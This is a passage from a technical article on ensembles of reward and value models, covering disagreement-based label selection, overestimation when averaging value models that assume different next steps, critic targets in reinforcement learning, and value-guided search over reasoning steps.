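The most direct test replaced the disagreement rule with random choice and sent the same share of prompts to the labeller. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels and did better overall in each of three paired runs. Singhal and colleagues also compared their method, *AERO*, with SEA, an earlier method that doesn't use disagreement to choose prompts. With *AERO*, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy won 15.3% of comparisons on a separate chat benchmark after 31,500 labels, compared with 14.2% after 45,300 labels with SEA. On an 8-billion-parameter policy, the two methods tied at 44.4%, but *AERO* needed 18,300 labels and SEA needed 27,300.

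To test averaging itself, Singhal and colleagues replaced the average prediction with that of one randomly chosen model on prompts where the models mostly agreed. The disputed prompts went to the labeller. The results were similar to those with averaging at first, then slightly worse for most of training.

This does counter the negative result of 2022, but the labeller in *AERO* was another reward model that always gave the same judgment on the same comparison. People contradict each other and themselves, and they dispute some comparisons because there is no clear answer. The evidence with human labels is less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks with labels from many crowd workers. None of the methods did better when it chose its own comparisons than when it received random ones,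 although none learned these preferences well either way.

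## Averaging value models that expect different next steps

A penalty for disagreement works only if the models' scores differ. Two value models can give an unfinished answer the same high value even when those values depend on different next steps, and the penalty then has no effect. Averaging such models can steer a policy to an unfinished answer from which no next step gets a high average score, so value models are the strongest example for the claim about conflicting guidance.

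### A value that drops from 1 to 0.5

In a constructed example, a policy can take a safe action worth 0.6, or it can take action L and then choose between x and y. Two value models have learned opposite rewards for x and y. Each calculates the value of L as if the policy will then choose the option that model rewards more.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean |
|--|--|--|--|
| Safe action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
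| Action L | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x, after L | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y, after L | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The policy takes L because its mean value is 1. One step later, the best available mean value is only 0.5, even though the policy reached the intended state. If a developer averages the rewards before planning, x and y are worth 0.5 each, so L is also worth 0.5 and the policy takes the safe action. Averaging rewards therefore prevents the trouble here, although it caused the trouble in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' toy problem.

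Both members rank L above the safe action, so the mean does too. The minimum and the variance penalty would also choose L.

Whether L is a mistake depends on what the policy can find out before its next choice. Suppose one of the two members is right, with equal probability. A policy that has to guess between x and y succeeds half the time. If a person told it after L which member was right, it would always succeed, and L would be worth 1. The mean of the two values is therefore correct for a policy that will learn which member is right before it has to choose. Decision theorists call the 0.5 difference between these two success rates the expected value of perfect information. In ordinary training, nobody supplies that information between two steps of an answer.

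### Why the mean of the maxima is too high

Let Vᵢ(π) be the value of policy π according to member i's rewards. Then

max over π of [average of Vᵢ(π)] ≤ average of [max over π of Vᵢ(π)].

The left side is the highest average value that a single policy can achieve, while the right side is the average of the members' values when each uses its own best policy. No policy can give a member more than that member's maximum, so the average for any single policy is at most the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal only if some policy is best for every member. The inequality also follows from convexity, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The argument assumes that the members agree about which states the actions lead to.

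*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this overestimate can mislead an agent when a task is divided among several value models and their values are added. In one example, an agent can reach the first model's goal, reach the second model's goal, or wait, and reaching either goal ends the game. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% as much. Each model's value for waiting is 0.9, because it is calculated as if the agent will go to that model's goal next. Waiting therefore totals 1.8 and reaching either goal totals 1, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

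Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and they found one in a maze game called Pac-Boy. Each value model handled one possible fruit, worth 1 point, and touching a ghost lost the agent 10 points. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the centre of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruit hardly counted and it went for the nearest one, but a little noise in the rewards made that version unstable. The models had different goals by design, so they probably conflicted more than several models of the same goal would.

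The gap comes entirely from later choices. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, for policies that keep some randomness, the gap is zero when only one choice remains and grows with the number of steps. Averages of reward models don't have this problem, because a reward model scores a finished answer, which leaves no later choice, and best-of-n takes the maximum only after averaging.

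### Randomness makes the gap smaller

Some training methods reward a policy for staying random as well as for earning reward. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α sets the amount of randomness. For this case, *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the exact difference between the averaged values and the values for the averaged reward. With two members, equal weights, one choice left and no discounting, it is

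−α · log Σ √(π₁(a) · π₂(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions and π₁ and π₂ are the members' own best policies. The more the two policies overlap, the smaller the difference.

In the constructed example with α = 1, member 1's policy chooses x 73% of the time and member 2's chooses it 27%, and the averaged value of L is only 0.12 too high. With α = 0.1, member 1's policy almost always chooses x, member 2's almost never does, and the averaged value is 0.43 too high. The drift penalty in RLHF should help similarly, since it also keeps the best policy random.

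Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) prove in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that the averaged values are never below the correct values, and exceed them by at most the difference between the models' policies, added up over future steps. Averaging does little harm if the models score the same action highest, or if each scores the other's top action about as high as its own.

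The limit is loose, but averaging worked well in their tests. They trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle, then combined the two sets of values. In ten attempts with the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and stacked the blocks three times. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks all ten times. The goals were compatible because many paths to the blocks also avoid the obstacle, whereas in the constructed example no action satisfies both members.

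### When every member evaluates the same policy

The gap disappears if all the members evaluate one fixed policy. Suppose the policy chooses x 70% of the time after L. Member 1 then values L at 0.7 and member 2 values it at 0.3. The mean is 0.5, which equals the value under the averaged rewards, and the policy takes the safe action.

This is the usual situation in RLHF, where developers refit the value model to the current policy. An ensemble of such models can still be wrong, but it doesn't average scores based on incompatible plans.

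Laroche and colleagues applied the same idea to the game Pac-Boy. Each of their value models estimated its own reward under the policy that the combined values produce, instead of under its own best policy. They proved that this leads to the best policy for the combined reward if every model receives the full state. Their Pac-Boy models received only the agent's position and their own fruit's position, so the proof didn't apply, but the agent still played almost perfectly at γ = 0.9. They also tried calculating every model's values as if future actions were random. This also removes the gap, but the agent avoided the ghosts too much and rarely ate all the fruit.

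Value models can compute their scores in different ways and still assume the same next steps. One might score a half-finished proof by its algebra and another by its resemblance to proofs that worked out. If both estimate how often the same policy will finish the proof, the correct score is the same for both, and averaging can reduce their errors just as it does for reward models. Conversely, two networks with nearly identical internals can assume different next steps if they learned from different policies.

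The mean can then be hard to interpret even if neither model is wrong. Suppose one policy would finish the proof 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. The mean, 60%, is the success rate if a coin toss decides which policy writes the rest of the proof. A third policy that mixes their steps might do better or worse, so the mean isn't an estimate of its success rate.

### Learning from one's own later estimates

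Value models also accumulate errors in a way that reward models don't. Many of them learn by bootstrapping, which means that a model's estimate for the next step helps to set its training target for the current one:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents call this kind of value model a critic. An error in the estimate for s′ carries into the target for the previous step, and later into the target for the step before that. If every step adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction and γ is 0.99, the total error approaches 10.

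Choosing the next action with the highest estimate biases these errors upwards. In a constructed example, two actions are both worth 0, and a critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. Averaging two independent critics' estimates for each action and then taking the higher average reduces the expected result to 0.375. Taking each critic's higher estimate first and then averaging leaves it at 0.5. The order matters here even though the critics have the same goal and differ only by chance.

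In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found that a standard method for controlling simulated robots clearly overestimated values. Their alternative, TD3, trains two critics and one policy. Both critics learn from the same target, which uses the lower of their two estimates for the policy's next action. TD3 makes other changes too, so they also ran it without the minimum to isolate the minimum's effect. The table shows average returns over ten runs of a million steps each.

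| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|--|--|--|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics improved results greatly on three tasks and hardly at all on the fourth. Fujimoto and colleagues didn't test the mean, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement averaging would have achieved. The minimum tends to underestimate values instead of overestimating them. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this less harmful, because a policy avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread those errors. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later variant that mixes the minimum with the average to correct the underestimate. TD3 is still used, for example in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement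 Learning* (2025).

### Shared or separate targets

With several critics, a developer has to decide whether they all learn from one target or each from its own. The choice determines how much of their disagreement survives. In the constructed example, suppose the policy always chooses x after L, and ignore discounting:

| Target for L | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean |
|--|--|--|--|
| Own estimate for own best action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
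| Own estimate for x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of both estimates for x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower of both estimates for x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same mean, but only the second shows that L is risky. A shared target gives every member the same number, so they agree on L even when they disagree about later steps.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, examine the choice between separate and shared targets in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't try new ones. They wanted a cautious value, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With separate targets, each critic adds up its own errors from later steps, and the spread of these totals sets the penalty. If the critics share a cautious target, training instead measures the spread at each step and adds up the spreads.

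The second method can go wrong because training a network on one state can lower its estimate for another, which gives some steps a negative weight in the sum. Suppose two independent errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and weights of 1 and −0.5. Adding the weighted standard deviations gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the intended penalty raises the value by 0.5. The standard deviation of the total is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8, and a standard deviation can never be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the two formulas for extremely wide networks. In 221 of 1,000 random simulations with simple linear models, shared targets produced at least one bonus instead of a penalty.

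They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a maze using recordings of other journeys. The policy had to join pieces of different journeys together, so it depended heavily on estimates for later steps. On the two datasets for the largest maze, 64 critics with separate targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, and four scored 46.8 and 58.2. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely at both ensemble sizes, although the code differed by only two lines. Ensembles that used less compute because their members shared most of a network failed under most settings.

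On easier running tasks, four critics with a shared minimum did as well as four with separate targets. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while separate targets were unaffected. These results don't test a plain mean, since the successful maze policies used the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. But they suggest that critics are more useful when each one's targets come from its own estimates.

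### Critics that differ on purpose

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) deliberately made critics less alike and got better results, the opposite of what we would expect if different internal paths spoiled an ensemble. It started with a method with two critics and a shared minimum target, and increased the number of critics. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the average over 18 datasets rose from 16.2 to 84.5. An earlier method that directly penalizes unfamiliar actions reached 73.7.

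Some tasks needed as many as 500 critics. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes, meaning how each estimate changes as the action changes. All the critics learn to give similar values to the recorded actions. If their slopes are also alike, they still agree some distance away from those actions, where none of them has any data, and their minimum gives no warning. For a small step of length k in direction w,

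variance of the estimates ≈ k² · variance of the slopes along w.

So they added a training term that penalizes critics for having similar slopes at the recorded actions. The average score hardly changed, at 85.2, but the tasks that had needed 200 to 500 critics now needed fewer than 50. The term made more difference to the score when data were scarce, raising it from 9.5 to 52.1 with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the need for large ensembles the main drawback of the plain minimum.

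The slopes describe how a critic's output changes with its input, so they give more information about its internal computation than a score does, but they don't identify the features it uses. The benefit also depends on taking the minimum of the critics' scores, which gives a lower estimate when they disagree, so it doesn't show that a mean would benefit equally.

The good results with a shared minimum seem to conflict with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues, but An and colleagues varied the number of critics by task and didn't use the mazes, where shared targets failed most clearly.

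### What diversity costs when members share data

Variety among ensemble members can do harm through the training data rather than through averaging. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten agents, each with its own value model and policy. The agents took turns playing one game each, and every agent learned from all the games. An agent trained alone received the same total amount of experience as the whole ensemble.

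The individual members did worse than the lone agent in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. This may be because each member had produced only a tenth of the data it learned from, and the rest came from members that behaved differently. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches of data, with 90% produced by one agent and 10% by the other. The agent that had produced 10% did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between the lone agent and the ensemble members.

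Combining the ten members at the end often made up for the loss. The members voted on each action in the Atari games, and Lin and colleagues averaged the members' actions in the robot tasks. In the Atari games where the combined agent beat the lone agent, the individual members usually did worse than the lone agent, so most of the benefit came from voting. In other games, voting didn't make up for the whole loss. Making the members more alike, by using fewer of them or sharing layers, improved the individuals but left less to gain from combining them.

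Lin and colleagues found a better compromise, which was to train each network to predict the other members' values as well, while its policy used only its own estimate. With a small store of past data, this cut the members' shortfall in a humanoid walking task from roughly 3,000 points to about 500, and the combined agents improved too. Reward models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons don't have this problem, because their outputs don't determine what data they learn from.

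### Several estimates from one value model

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) contains a rare test of a plain mean. Some agents learn a value model and a world model, which predicts the next state and reward. Such an agent can estimate a state's value directly, or it can predict one or more steps ahead and add the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final state. Filos and colleagues call the estimates from different numbers of steps an implicit value ensemble, since they all come from the same two trained models.

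In five small arcade games, the experiments compared single estimates with the mean of the estimates for zero to five imagined steps. Scores are averaged over three runs.

| Game | One step | Five steps | Mean |
|--|--|--|--|
| Asterix | 15.1 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Breakout | 13.8 | 4.2 | 22.0 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Seaquest | 4.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Space Invaders | 53.9 | 28.6 | 97.3 |

The mean did best in four games and tied in the fifth. Each estimate in this agent assumes the actions that its own calculation rates best, so the estimates could depend on different next steps. Averaging them still helped. But the members shared one learned reward, which rules out a conflict as sharp as the one over x and y.

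Disagreement between the estimates was higher in states that the agent hadn't seen in training. Disagreement is usually penalized, but Filos and colleagues added it to the mean to encourage exploration. In a walking task where only good walking earned any reward, an agent that used the mean alone scored 210, and one that used the mean plus the standard deviation scored 330. An agent has a reason to seek out disagreement only if it can try an action and see what happens, which it can't do when it learns from fixed data.

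### Searching through reasoning steps

All of these experiments used games or robots, but value models can guide a language model's reasoning in much the same way. The language model proposes several next steps for a half-finished solution, a value model scores each, and the search continues from the best. If the members all estimate how often the same language model would finish the solution correctly, their mean has no gap. If each member instead predicts the result of a search guided by its own scores, their mean can reproduce the problem with L. For example, one member might give a half-finished proof a high value because its search would finish the proof by induction, and another because its search would finish it by contradiction.

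Searching further ahead can reduce the error. In the constructed example, a search that looks one step past L finds that x and y both average 0.5, so it values L at 0.5 and chooses the safe action. If the members' values are exact for their own rewards, each extra step of search lowers the overestimate or leaves it unchanged, and the estimate never falls below the right value. A real search tries only a few of the possible next steps, so it can miss good ones.

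Training for consistency can also help, but only if it applies to the combined value. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot controller that uses several value estimates to search through imagined actions. They noticed that the value of a state often failed to match the predicted reward plus the value of the next state, and that these mismatches built up during the search, so they added a training term to reduce them. In the constructed example, applying such a term to each member along its own plan would change nothing, because each member's value stays at 1 and only the mean drops to 0.5.

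This also suggests a simple check for a language model's value ensemble. At each step of a search, a developer could compare the mean value of the current state with the highest mean value among the next steps. A drop might only mean that the search found no good step or that the earlier estimate was too high. But if the highest mean falls while each member still scores its own best next step as highly as the current state, the members' values depend on different next steps.
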